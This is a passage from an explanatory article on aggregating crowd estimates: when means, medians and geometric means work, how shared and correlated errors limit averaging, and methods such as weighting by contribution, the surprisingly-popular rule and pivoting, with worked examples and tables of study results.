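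The median does not always get closer to the truth as the crowd grows. Dietrich and List prove that it does if people guess independently and each has a better than even chance of not guessing too high, and also of not guessing too low. Most people who looked at the fuller jars guessed too low, so adding more people would only have settled the median more firmly on a number that was too low. A possible remedy is to use a guess ranked above the median. Going by the fitted lines, the true number would sit about 59 per cent of the way up the ranked guesses for the jar of 659, and about 69 per cent for the jar of 27,852. As with the other corrections, this requires knowing the size of the bias beforehand.

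Estimating several connected quantities causes a different problem. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts each forecast a country's productivity (output per worker), its number of workers, and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is productivity multiplied by the number of workers. Each expert's figures are consistent with one another.

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) | Productivity × workers |
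|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Mean | 103 | 30 | 3,016 | 3,090 |

The panel's figures are inconsistent with each other. Its median productivity and median workforce imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but its median GDP is 2,900 billion. The means are also inconsistent, by 74 billion.

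The geometric mean avoids the problem here. It gives about 102,300 euros, 29.4 million workers and 3,004 billion euros, and the first two multiply to give the third, apart from rounding. This always works for products, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The ordinary mean does the same for sums. If each expert's figures for men and women add up to that expert's total, the means will add up too. Neither mean is guaranteed to keep the figures consistent when a problem includes both sums and products, as most budgets do.

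Dietrich and List show that when three or more quantities constrain one another in this way, any rule that accepts every consistent set of opinions, always gives a consistent answer, and treats people and competing opinions evenhandedly will sometimes let a person gain by misreporting. The median avoids this problem, but its answers can be inconsistent. The geometric mean, applied to products, gives consistent answers but can be manipulated, as the ordinary mean can.

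They suggest a compromise for panels that want to keep the median. The panel chooses some quantities as premises, takes the median of each, and calculates the rest. With productivity and workers as the premises, GDP is 2,756 billion euros. The result depends on which premises the panel chooses. If it starts from workers and GDP instead, GDP stays at its median of 2,900 billion euros, and productivity is about 111,500 euros, 5,500 more than its median. The method suits questions with an obvious order of calculation, such as Hampshire College's alumni problem, where the total can be calculated from the number of graduates per year and the number of years.

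### Rules of thumb

A group that can't test the rules on similar questions could start from the table below. The advice on voting and connected quantities is based on proofs, but the advice on accuracy has much weaker support, which comes from guesses about one ox and five jars and from the distribution of people's guesses on a few dozen questions.

| Kind of question | What to use | Why |
|---|---|---|
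| A familiar quantity that nobody gets wildly wrong, such as an ox's weight | The mean, or the median if some entries may be mistakes | The mean is steadier when errors are roughly normal, and it was exact at Plymouth |
| A quantity that people may misjudge by factors of ten, such as the stars in the Milky Way | The median, or the geometric mean if no guess is absurdly low | Jayles and colleagues found log guesses peaking near the truth, with fat tails; the answer may still be too low |
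| Hundreds or thousands of visible objects | Halfway between the mean and the median, or a corrected estimate if there are about 200 earlier guesses | It was the hardest standard rule to beat in the simulations by Kao and colleagues |
| A sum of money that the guessers have a stake in | The median | Dietrich and List prove that no one can gain by exaggerating alone |
| Several quantities that must fit together | The mean for sums, the geometric mean for products, or medians of the parts and then a calculation | Separate medians can contradict one another |

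## When does averaging fail?

Apart from the corrections for a known bias, all of these rules find the centre of the guesses, so they fail when the centre is in the wrong place. This happens when people share an error, which averaging cannot remove. The expected squared error of the mean of n guesses is

b² + s²[(1 − r)/n + r]

Here b is the bias, s² is the variance of each person's errors around that bias, and r is the average correlation between two people's errors. r is 0 if guesses are independent and 1 if everyone makes the same error. As the crowd size n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, which leaves a minimum of b² + r·s².

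The diversity prediction theorem describes a single set of guesses, whereas this formula describes what to expect over many questions of the same kind. Bias is error in the same direction on question after question, as when people underestimate the number of beads in full jars. Errors are correlated when people tend to miss in the same direction as each other on a given question, though that direction can change from one question to the next. Economists who all miss a recession one year and a boom a few years later have correlated errors, even if they have no bias.

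To derive the formula, subtract the bias from each person's error and call the remainder e. The expected squared error of the mean is b² plus the average of n² products, one for every way of multiplying one person's e by another's or by itself. The n products of a person's e with itself average s², and the n(n − 1) products of two different people's e average r·s². Together they give

[n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²[(1 − r)/n + r]

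Suppose people look up the lengths of rivers in the same atlas and later estimate them from memory. The atlas is typically off by 50 km, in either direction, and each person independently misremembers its figure by about another 100 km. Then s² is 50² + 100², or 12,500, and r is 2,500/12,500, or 0.2. The table shows the typical miss of the mean, the square root of its expected squared error. In the last column, the atlas also understates lengths by 50 km on average.

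| Guessers | Independent errors, no bias (km) | r = 0.2, no bias (km) | r = 0.2, bias of 50 km (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 112 | 122 |
| 5 | 50 | 67 | 84 |
| 25 | 22 | 54 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 50 | 71 |

### How many independent guessers is a crowd worth?

The mean of n guesses whose errors have correlation r varies as much as the mean of n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent guesses. With no bias and r = 0.2, 25 people are as accurate as about 4.3 independent guessers (25/5.8). However large the crowd, this number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5 here. In the table, five independent guessers miss by 50 km, and so do a thousand people who read the same atlas. If r were 0.5, no crowd would be more accurate than two independent guessers.

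The crowd's guesses alone don't show this problem. The 25 atlas readers differ from one another only because each misremembers by about 100 km. Someone who saw their guesses but not the answer would divide 100 by the square root of 25 and expect the mean to miss by 20 km. The mean actually misses by 54 km, or by 73 km with the bias. Measuring r requires many questions with known answers, to check whether people miss in the same direction on the same questions.

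Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the same formula to panels that judge job applicants or research papers. If the lasting preferences of twelve judges have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores reduces the bias from those preferences only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging also reduces random, moment-to-moment errors to 29% of a single judge's, so the panel's scores look steady but are almost as biased as one judge's.

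Shared error also limits how much a vote improves with more voters. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones. Averaging numerical guesses leaves all of their shared error in the result, but the majority of a large enough group will still choose correctly as long as whatever the voters share never makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

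### Misleading cues

Averaging can fail when almost everyone makes the same mistake. Clearer Thinking (2016), a website about reasoning and decisions, asked people how much a sum of money would be worth after 30 years of compound growth. The answer was $1,047, but the median guess was $360, which the money would have reached after about 19 years. The vast majority guessed too low because compound growth is hard to work out in one's head. A few people suspected that the answer was much higher but overshot it badly.

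The cue can also come from outside the question. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) describes two groups who look at the same jar of sweets. If someone mentions the number 400 in passing to one group and 800 to the other, the groups' average guesses will be very different. Adding more people to either group wouldn't help, since they would hear the same number.

An experiment in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) measured each group's shared bias, which is how far its members' first answers departed, on average, from the evidence. Members of groups with a larger shared bias earned less and made larger errors in all three versions of the experiment, even after controlling for each member's own initial bias. Part of the harm came when people revised their answers after hearing from similarly biased peers.

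### Football bettors and inflated point spreads

People can also stay wrong even when they have money at stake and get regular feedback. Bettors on American football often bet against a point spread, a handicap for the stronger team. Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, gives the example of a game in which the New England Patriots were favoured by 6.5 points over the Pittsburgh Steelers. Bettors had to predict whether the Patriots would win by more than that. Bookmakers try to set the spread so that each team has a 50 per cent chance of beating it.

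In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) raised the point spreads to put favourites at a disadvantage. For example, if the accurate spread is 6.5 points and the researchers raise it to 10, the favourite will beat the spread less than half the time, so the underdog is the better bet. Over a season, football fans bet more than $20,000 against these spreads. They still chose the favourite 89 per cent of the time, according to the press release *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010). Even bettors the researchers warned about the inflated spreads chose the favourite 83 per cent of the time.

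The bias grew over the season. Simmons and colleagues think bettors explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced their reliance on intuition. For instance, a bettor might credit a win to good judgment and blame a loss on a fluke.

When fans instead estimated the margin of victory, their predictions were unbiased and more accurate. They seem to have known enough to bet well, but having to choose between two teams led them to ignore what they knew. In the talk *Elephants Weigh More Than…Elephants*, Simmons (2012) argued that intuition biases many decisions about whether a quantity is too high or too low, especially when people feel sure of their intuition. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against majority votes on such questions, but it doesn't show that averaging numerical guesses fails.

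Asking people for a number doesn't always remove their preference for favourites. In *Goal-line oracles*, a recent study of English football, participants predicted each team's expected goals, a measure of how good its scoring chances are. The crowd was reasonably accurate overall but overestimated the "big six" clubs and underestimated the others. Shank's *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd* found that the share of American football bets placed on the favourite rises as more people bet, so a larger crowd does not seem to correct this bias.

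### Relying on the same sources

In the atlas example, r·s² is 2,500, the square of the atlas's error. When a huge crowd of its readers is averaged, their lapses of memory cancel out and the mean matches the figure in the atlas, including its error. If half of them used a second atlas that was equally inaccurate but had independent errors, the mean would miss by 35 km instead of 50 km.

A crowd can even do better with several worse sources than with one good one. Suppose the crowd is split evenly among five worse atlases, each of which typically misses by 80 km, independently of the others. The mean of a huge crowd would then typically miss by only 36 km, which is less than if everyone used the best atlas. Similarly, *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) found in two experiments, with 947 and 1,198 participants, that crowds were accurate because people chose different decision aids, and that most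 people didn't need to choose the best one.

Language models also share many of their errors when they answer estimation questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the errors of 15 small models on Fermi questions. The average correlation between two models was 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 in checks that reduced the influence of questions with extremely large or small answers. At a correlation of 0.65, 15 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the errors had been independent, pooling would have reduced the models' bias by a factor of 3.87, but it didn't reduce the bias at all on the main set of questions.

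The models may have made the same mistakes because they learned from similar text or because the questions misled them. Wrong answers in the key would also look like shared errors, since every correct guess would appear to miss in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key, but removing them changed the results only slightly. An Estimathon organiser with a wrong answer on the answer sheet could also mistakenly conclude that the teams shared an error.

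### When only a few people know

Averaging also does badly when a few people know the answer and the rest share a bias. Suppose that 5 people out of 100 know a country's population and the other 95 guess half of it on average. The mean will be 52.5 per cent of the true figure. The median will do no better if most of the 95 guess too low, because it will then fall among their guesses. Reia and Fontanari repeat the example that if everyone in France guessed India's gross domestic product, the average would probably be wildly off, despite the number of guesses.

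Even when guesses are unbiased, averaging can make a small team's estimate worse than its best member's. If one of six members knows the answer and the other five make independent errors of about 100, the mean of all six is typically off by about 37. The team would do better to use the expert's answer, if it can tell who the expert is.

In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri distinguish between fields with a large element of luck, such as picking stocks, and fields in which some people are demonstrably more skilled. Crowds are hard to beat when luck plays a large part. When skill differs, a smaller group of skilled people could do better than everyone together, but it is difficult to identify them before the answers are known.

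On a yes-or-no question, taking a majority vote can make a common mistake more likely. If each of 25 independent voters has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority has only a 15 per cent chance. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, found that crowds helped most on pairs that about 70 per cent of individuals judged correctly. On easier pairs there was little left to improve, and on harder ones the majority was often wrong or too small to help much.

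### How often do crowds beat their members?

Whether averaging fails depends on whether the crowd has to beat its average member, most of its members or the best of them. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) uses the easiest of these benchmarks. It defines a crowd as wise if a weighted average of its guesses has a lower expected squared error than the guess of a member drawn at random. The draw can favour some members, such as those with a better record.

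When they reanalysed the football experiment, the crowd was wise in every version of it, even though it was biased and not particularly accurate. This doesn't contradict Simmons and colleagues, who asked whether the crowd made good predictions. If everyone has the same bias, the formula makes the gain from averaging

(b² + s²) − (b² + s²[(1 − r)/n + r]) = s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/n)

Averaging 25 atlas readers' guesses reduces the expected squared error by 9,600 whether or not the atlas is biased, because the bias adds the same amount to the error of a single guess and of the average. The diversity prediction theorem guarantees that a simple average does at least as well, in expected squared error, as a member drawn with equal chances. If some members are more likely to be drawn, the same guarantee holds for an average that weights each guess by its member's chance of being drawn. The size of the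 gain is therefore more informative than whether the crowd counts as wise.

Davis-Stober and colleagues also conclude that averaging is almost always better than trying to pick the best member, unless the group can identify that person with certainty. The ideal crowd in their analysis has negatively correlated errors, so one person tends to guess too high when another guesses too low. They compare this to hedging an investment by buying an asset that does well when the others do badly. Large crowds can't have much of this advantage, since the average correlation among n people's errors can't be lower than −1/(n − 1).

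Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, used a harder benchmark by ranking the crowd among its own members. They collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions, 20 in each of 50 subject areas. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the others. Among people who had not seen anyone else's answers, the crowd ranked on average at the 66th percentile on numerical questions and the 60th on multiple-choice questions. The numerical result is less impressive than it looks, because a median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the guesses and so could hardly have ranked below the 50th percentile.

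The crowd ranked much higher over all 20 questions in a subject than on single questions, reaching the 86th percentile in numerical subjects and the 87th in multiple-choice ones. About a third of people beat the crowd on a typical numerical question, but they were often different people each time. The crowd was rarely the best on any one question, but it was more consistent than most individuals.

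This advantage was smaller in subjects where the same people kept doing well. For retail prices, the crowd ranked 32 points higher over the whole subject than on single questions, because few people were consistently good at guessing them. For country populations, it ranked only 13 points higher, and a group of knowledgeable people stayed ahead of the crowd.

Two analyses of the Survey of Professional Forecasters give weaker support for averaging. In the survey, a few dozen economists predict figures such as unemployment and inflation without seeing one another's forecasts. Reia and Fontanari took the mean of the forecasts in each of 8,650 cases. The mean beat every economist in 1.7 per cent of cases and most of them in 66.8 per cent. In one case, 85 per cent of the economists beat the mean because four of the 39 had made extreme forecasts that skewed it.

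Reia and Fontanari compared the economists' forecasts with simulated ones that were just as spread out but independent and centred on the truth. The mean of the simulated forecasts beat every individual forecast in 16.3 per cent of cases and most of them in 99.8 per cent. In 85 per cent of the real cases, the mean was too far off to be plausibly explained by independent, unbiased errors. Reia and Fontanari conclude that the forecasts were biased, but correlated errors could also explain the result. For example, a financial crisis that no economist foresaw would produce it even if economists were right on average over the decades.

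Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, extended the analysis to 15,455 cases and also compared the sizes of the errors:

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| The closest economist in each case | 15% |
| Mean of the economists | 20% |
| Median of the economists | 19% |
| An economist picked at random | 22% |
| A standard statistical model that uses only past values | 31% |

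If the economists' errors had been independent and unbiased, averaging would have reduced the 22 per cent error to roughly 4 per cent, given an average of 35 economists per case. In this setting, averaging was barely more accurate than asking one economist. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari think that crowds have a good reputation mostly because people retell the successes and forget the rest.

They also argue that the economists were biased, on the evidence that lopsided sets of forecasts were no less accurate than symmetrical ones. This argument is weak because a set of guesses can be lopsided and still have an accurate mean, as at Plymouth, or be symmetrical but centred on the wrong number.

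Comparing an average with whichever economist came closest is a very demanding test, because nobody knows beforehand who that will be, and luck helps decide it. The mean beat every economist in 1.5 per cent of cases and the median did so in 2.6 per cent. This was no better than an economist picked at random from 35, who would come first in about 2.9 per cent of cases, although the crowd's average error was smaller. An average seldom comes first partly because it cannot beat everyone unless some forecasts are too high and others too low.

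*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a paper on combining language models' forecasts, argues against the sceptics that the size of a crowd's advantage depends on who is in it, how they are asked and how their answers are combined. The economists are a hard case for averaging because they use much the same public data and are all caught out by the same surprises. Reia and Fontanari also studied students' guesses of everyday quantities, and the results varied widely between tasks. The fifth column below shows how far the mean would typically have missed if the students' errors had been independent and unbiased, given the spread of their guesses.

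| Task | Students | True value | Miss of the mean | Expected miss | Students the mean beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a paper strip | 139 | 22.4 cm | 0.4 cm | 0.3 cm | 85% |
| Weight of a bag of beans | 97 | 1.75 kg | 0.16 kg | 0.08 kg | 84% |
| Sweets in a jar | 105 | 636 | 105 | 22 | 70% |
| Pages in a book | 140 | 784 | 224 | 17 | 62% |

The mean was more accurate than most of the students' guesses every time, but it was about 29 per cent too low for the book and less than 2 per cent too low for the paper strip. The strip was almost exactly as long as a hand span, a traditional unit of 22.86 cm, so the students may have had a good measure to compare it with. They seem to have had no such measure for the book, and most of the error in their average was an error they shared.

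## How many guessers are needed, and should some count for more?

A handful of people gives most of the benefit of a crowd. In the formula for the expected squared error of the mean, b² + s²[(1 − r)/n + r], only the term s²(1 − r)/n depends on the number of guessers, n. Adding a second guesser halves this term. The third, fourth and fifth guessers remove a further sixth, twelfth and twentieth of its original value. Five people therefore remove 80 per cent of the error that averaging can remove, and ten people remove 90 per cent.

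The table gives the typical miss of the mean for the river lengths, assuming no bias.

| Guessers | Independent errors (km) | Atlas readers, r = 0.2 (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 112 |
| 2 | 79 | 87 |
| 3 | 65 | 76 |
| 5 | 50 | 67 |
| 10 | 35 | 59 |
| 20 | 25 | 55 |
| 100 | 11 | 51 |

Even when people's errors are independent, halving the group's typical error takes four times as many people. Among the atlas readers, going from 10 people to 100 reduces the error less than adding the third person did. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, cite a 1978 paper by Libby and Blashfield which reported that most of the gain came from the first three judges.

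An extra guesser can be less accurate than the others and still improve the average. Suppose n people have independent, unbiased errors with variance s², and they add someone whose errors have variance v. The expected squared error of the mean changes from s²/n to (n·s² + v)/(n + 1)², which is smaller if v is less than (2 + 1/n)·s². A person working alone can therefore expect to improve by averaging with anyone whose typical error is less than about 1.7 times their own, and for a team of five the limit is about 1.5 times. The limit is lower if the newcomer tends to make the same errors as the team.

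### Several guesses from one person

Someone with nobody to ask can guess twice and average them. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 with eight general-knowledge questions. Participants answered all eight and then, without warning, had to give a second, different guess for each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. Another group gave their second guesses three weeks later, and averaging helped them more, presumably because they had forgotten some of what led to their first answers. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014), a replication of the study, did not find this advantage of waiting.

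*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) has far more data. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the Dutch chain Holland Casino invited visitors to guess how many small objects filled a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass. The closest guessers shared €100,000. Players could guess more than once, and the three contests drew about 1.2 million entries.

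| Year | Players | Objects | Geometric mean of all entries | Ordinary mean of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 163,719 | 12,564 | 10,168 (19% low) | 74,936 (496% high) |
| 2014 | 154,790 | 23,363 | 15,986 (32% low) | 104,209 (346% high) |
| 2015 | 162,275 | 22,186 | 41,278 (86% high) | 224,278 (911% high) |

The ordinary mean beat only 10 to 14 per cent of the entries. The geometric mean beat 90 per cent in 2013 but only about half in 2015, so even a crowd of 160,000 could be badly wrong.

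Van Dolder and van den Assem therefore measured accuracy by squared log error. In 2013, among players who guessed more than once, this error averaged 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses, and 2.47 when each player's two guesses were averaged. A typical first guess was off by a factor of almost six, and a typical average of the two by a factor of just under five. Averaging the first guesses of two different players would have reduced the squared log error to roughly 1.6, assuming that first guesses centred on about the same number as all the entries.

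They also calculated how many different people's first guesses would give the same accuracy as repeated guesses from one person. Five guesses from one person were as accurate as first guesses from 1.44 to 1.66 people, and ten were as accurate as those from 1.63 to 1.96. An unlimited number would match 1.59 to 2.06 people, depending on the sample. Combining your first guess with one other person's is therefore about as accurate as combining an unlimited number of your own.

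The limit arises because part of a person's error is the same every time. A player who misjudges the shape of the glass will probably do so again tomorrow. Call the variance of this personal bias τ² and the variance of the error that changes from guess to guess σ². Averaging guesses from T people divides both by T, whereas averaging endless guesses from one person removes σ² but leaves all of τ². The bias that everybody shares remains either way. The two averages are equally accurate when

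(τ² + σ²)/T = τ², or T = 1 + σ²/τ²

Some of the gain from repeated guesses came from players improving over time. Averaging each player's guesses in random order removed this effect and lowered T to between 1.46 and 1.57, which means personal bias varied about twice as much as the changing error.

Waiting helped in the casino data. Averaging a player's first two guesses reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 per cent if the player entered both at once, and by about 30 per cent if more than five weeks passed between them. The correlation between the two guesses fell from over 0.8 to about 0.5. But players chose when to guess and were free to talk to one another, so waiting may not explain the whole difference. Even with very long gaps, and with the effect of learning removed, averaging any number of one player's guesses was estimated to help less than averaging guesses from two people. Averaging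 five guesses made in quick succession was at least as accurate as averaging two made more than six days apart.

In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig suggested a faster way to get a different second guess. The guesser supposes that the first guess is wrong, considers which assumption might have caused the error, and guesses again from a different one. For example, a casino player who had multiplied the number of layers by the number of objects in each layer could start again from the volume of the glass. Van Dolder and van den Assem cite several experiments in which second guesses based on different knowledge or assumptions made averaging more useful. But a change of method may not be essential. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* describes a controlled experiment in which people estimated numbers of objects. Averaging their own guesses helped even without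 a long delay.

If accuracy is all that matters, two people with two problems should usually both guess at each problem rather than split them, unless each person knows much more about one of the problems.

### Choosing people by track record

In January 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of its panel of roughly 50 economists over the previous six months. Over the next six months, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. Mannes and colleagues use his case to show the risk of relying on the person who was most accurate last time. They propose ranking people by past accuracy and taking the plain average of the estimates from the top few, typically three to six people.

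This requires past guesses with known answers from everyone in the crowd. Mannes and colleagues tested it on 40 sets of laboratory data, with nearly 1,400 participants, and on about 28,000 economists' forecasts of six American indicators. The table gives each method's average miss as a share of the average individual's miss. The small crowds are averages over groups of two to ten people.

| Method | Laboratory guesses | Economic forecasts |
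|---|---|---|
| Best person in the last round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best person over all past rounds | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Everyone's mean | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Small crowd, chosen on the last round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small crowd, chosen on all past rounds | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Small crowds clearly beat the best individual, but their advantage over the mean of everyone's guesses was modest. The top seven laboratory guessers, chosen on their full record, missed by 0.56, about 11 per cent less than that mean. When guessers were chosen on the last round alone, no small crowd in the laboratory data beat the mean. Among economists, the top three from the last round beat it by about 5 per cent. Mannes, Soll and Larrick's 2014 analysis of 90 data sets favoured crowds of five. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri also found that past results in fantasy football could identify smaller crowds that beat the full one.

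People like this method but choose too few experts. Mannes and colleagues paid 80 students to predict interest rates over 24 periods by relying on any of 11 economists. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11 chose the single economist 80 per cent of the time. Those who could also pick a small group picked one 59 per cent of the time, most often a group of two. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time. Averaging all 11 gave a mean error of 0.48, compared with 0.51 for the previous period's top two and 0.47 for its top three.

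### Weighting people by what they add

A person's own accuracy can be a poor guide to how much they help the crowd. Take the four guesses of the Eiffel Tower's height, whose mean misses by 76 m, and leave out one person at a time:

| Guess (m) | Own miss (m) | Miss of the mean without this person (m) | Effect of including them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 224 | 176 | 100 m better |
| 200 | 124 | 143 | 67 m better |
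| 500 | 176 | 43 | 33 m worse |
| 800 | 476 | 57 | 19 m worse |

The person who guessed 100 m was less accurate than the one who guessed 500 m but helped the crowd most, by offsetting the high guesses. This could be luck on a single question, so Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, average each person's effect on the crowd's accuracy over many past questions. They call this average the person's contribution. They drop everyone whose contribution is not positive and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

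Budescu and Chen tested this on volunteers who gave probabilities for 104 current events. Of the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events, about 220 had positive contributions. The researchers predicted each event using weights calculated from the other events, and scored the predictions from 0 to 100, where always answering "50 per cent" earns 75.

| Weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| In proportion to contribution | 88.26 |
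| Equal, positive contributors only | 86.46 |
| Equal, all 420 people | 83.73 |
| Based on own past scores, top 220 people | 80.07 |
| Based on own past scores, all 420 people | 77.35 |

Contribution weights closed 28 per cent of the gap between the plain mean and a perfect score. More than half of that gain came from dropping people. On 90 later events, the weighted forecast beat the plain mean 71 times and raised the average score from 83.56 to 87.90. Budescu and Chen call this a 39 per cent improvement, although the two averages give about 26 per cent.

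Weighting people by their own scores worked worse than not weighting them. Budescu and Chen explain that nearly everyone scores well on some events and badly on others, so it is hard to tell from these scores who knows more than the crowd. The volunteers also chose which events to forecast, and some may have picked easier ones. Track records may have worked better for Mannes and colleagues partly because their laboratory participants had all answered the same questions.

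In the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, the gain was smaller. Contribution weights raised the average score for inflation forecasts from 57.9 to 61.0, and a plain average of the six best contributors reached 62.6. For economic growth, every method scored below the 57.15 that a forecaster would get by assigning equal probability to all seven possible ranges.

### Confidence and resistance to influence

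If there are no past results to base weights on, the simplest method is to ask people how sure they are. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, tested this with data from an experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, in which 144 people answered six questions about Switzerland and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They took the geometric mean of the guesses from people at or above each confidence level. No level gave an estimate significantly different from the whole crowd's.

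What people did after seeing others' guesses was more informative. Madirolas and de Polavieja measured how far each person moved towards the group on a logarithmic scale:

social weight = (log of second guess − log of first guess) / (log of group's estimate − log of first guess)

If the group's estimate is 400 km, someone who moves from 200 to 283 km has a social weight of 0.5, and someone who stays at 200 km has a weight of 0. The method keeps people with weights near zero and takes the geometric mean of their first guesses. It therefore needs two rounds of guessing but no past results.

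| Question | True value | Everyone | People who resisted influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 302 | 714 |
| Rapes registered in Switzerland in 2006 | 639 | 257 | 624 |
| Assaults registered in Switzerland in 2006 | 9,272 | 3,685 | 6,170 |
| Inhabitants per square kilometre | 184 | 115 | 171–177 |

The evidence is thin, although the gains look enormous. The last row comes from a different version of the method, which clusters similar people, because the first version found nothing there. On the border question, the clustering version gave only 422 to 512 km. On two more questions, neither version found a distinct group of resisters. The crowd guessed far too low on all four questions in the table, so a rule that kept the higher guesses would have looked good too. A better test would use one version chosen in advance and include questions on which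 crowds guess too high.

The method may work because people who measured the border as a straight line between its ends, about 288 km, knew this was crude and deferred to others. Someone who remembered how the border winds would have had less reason to accept a low number. Both might have said they were unsure, which would help explain why stated confidence was almost unrelated to resistance.

### Asking people what others will guess

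Another way to find hidden knowledge is to ask everyone for their own answer and for a prediction of other people's answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed this for questions with a fixed set of answers. Their rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predict, according to their summary in The Living Library's *A solution to the single question crowd wisdom problem*.

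Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People put the chance at 65 per cent on average but expect others to put it at 75 per cent. "No" is then more popular than predicted, and it is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also expect many others to get it wrong, so they lower the average answer more than the average prediction. Prelec and colleagues prove that choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted finds the best answer under certain assumptions about how people vote, and that choosing the most popular or most confident answer can fail under the same assumptions.

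*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) presents a method called pivoting for numerical questions. Suppose a river is 1,000 km long, but everyone has seen an atlas that gives 800 km. Each person also has a private clue, such as a boat trip along part of the river, and these clues differ but average 1,000 km. Everyone gives equal weight to the atlas and their own clue, so a person whose clue suggests 1,100 km guesses 950, and one whose clue suggests 900 km guesses 850. The mean guess is 900 km, because every guess includes half of the atlas's error.

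Now each person predicts the average of the others' guesses. They know the others have seen the atlas too, and they expect the others' clues to average out near the true length, for which their best estimate is their own guess. The person who guessed 950 km therefore predicts 875, halfway between 800 and 950, and the person who guessed 850 predicts 825. The mean prediction is 850 km.

The mean guess is 50 km above the mean prediction, which suggests that people's private clues point to a longer river than the atlas does. The minimal pivot, Palley and Soll's cautious version, adds this gap to the mean guess:

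900 + 50 = 950 km

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, adds it twice:

900 + 2 × 50 = 1,000 km

The second answer is exactly right only because people gave their clues half the weight. With a weight of w, the gap is w times the error of the mean, so the ideal correction is the gap divided by w, but the organiser doesn't know w.

| Weight on private clues | Mean guess | Mean prediction | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
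|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 850 | 812.5 | 887.5 | 925 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 850 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 960 | 928 | 992 | 1,024 |

In the last row, the neutral pivot overshoots but is still closer to the true value than the mean guess. Rilling proves that, for a large crowd that reasons this way, adding any amount up to twice the gap never gives a larger expected squared error than the plain mean, but adding more can.

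Pivoting needs one extra answer per person and no past results. Rilling compared the two versions on existing data, with crowds of 46 to 125 people. These are the typical misses on the numerical tasks:

| Task | Plain mean | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot | Reduction with neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 | 9% |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 | 13% |
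| Coin's chance of heads (%), everyone has private evidence | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 | 30% |
| Same, some people have private evidence | 12.77 | 10.74 | 9.36 | 27% |
| Same, some people share extra evidence | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.54 | 8% |

The largest gains came from the coin experiments, where researchers controlled what people saw to match the theory. Gains were about a tenth for food and groceries, which are closer to ordinary guessing. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, by Palley and Satopää (2023), uses the same two answers to give each person an individual weight. In Rilling's comparison, this method beat the minimal pivot on both food and groceries but did not beat the neutral pivot.

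Pivoting works only if people know roughly what others are relying on. Someone who underestimates the number of beads in a jar probably doesn't realise that others do too, and may predict that they will guess the same number. The gap is then zero and pivoting changes nothing. Prior beliefs can also interfere. In the coin experiments, people's answers drifted towards 50 per cent, perhaps because they expected coins to be fair. Palley and Soll found that pivoting helped less with coins that nearly always landed the same way.

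### Why equal weights are hard to beat

If we knew exactly how accurate each person was and how much their errors overlapped, we could calculate weights at least as good as equal ones. In practice, we have to estimate both from past guesses, and small mistakes in those estimates can make the weights much worse.

Take two unbiased people with typical errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r between their errors. The best weight for the first person is

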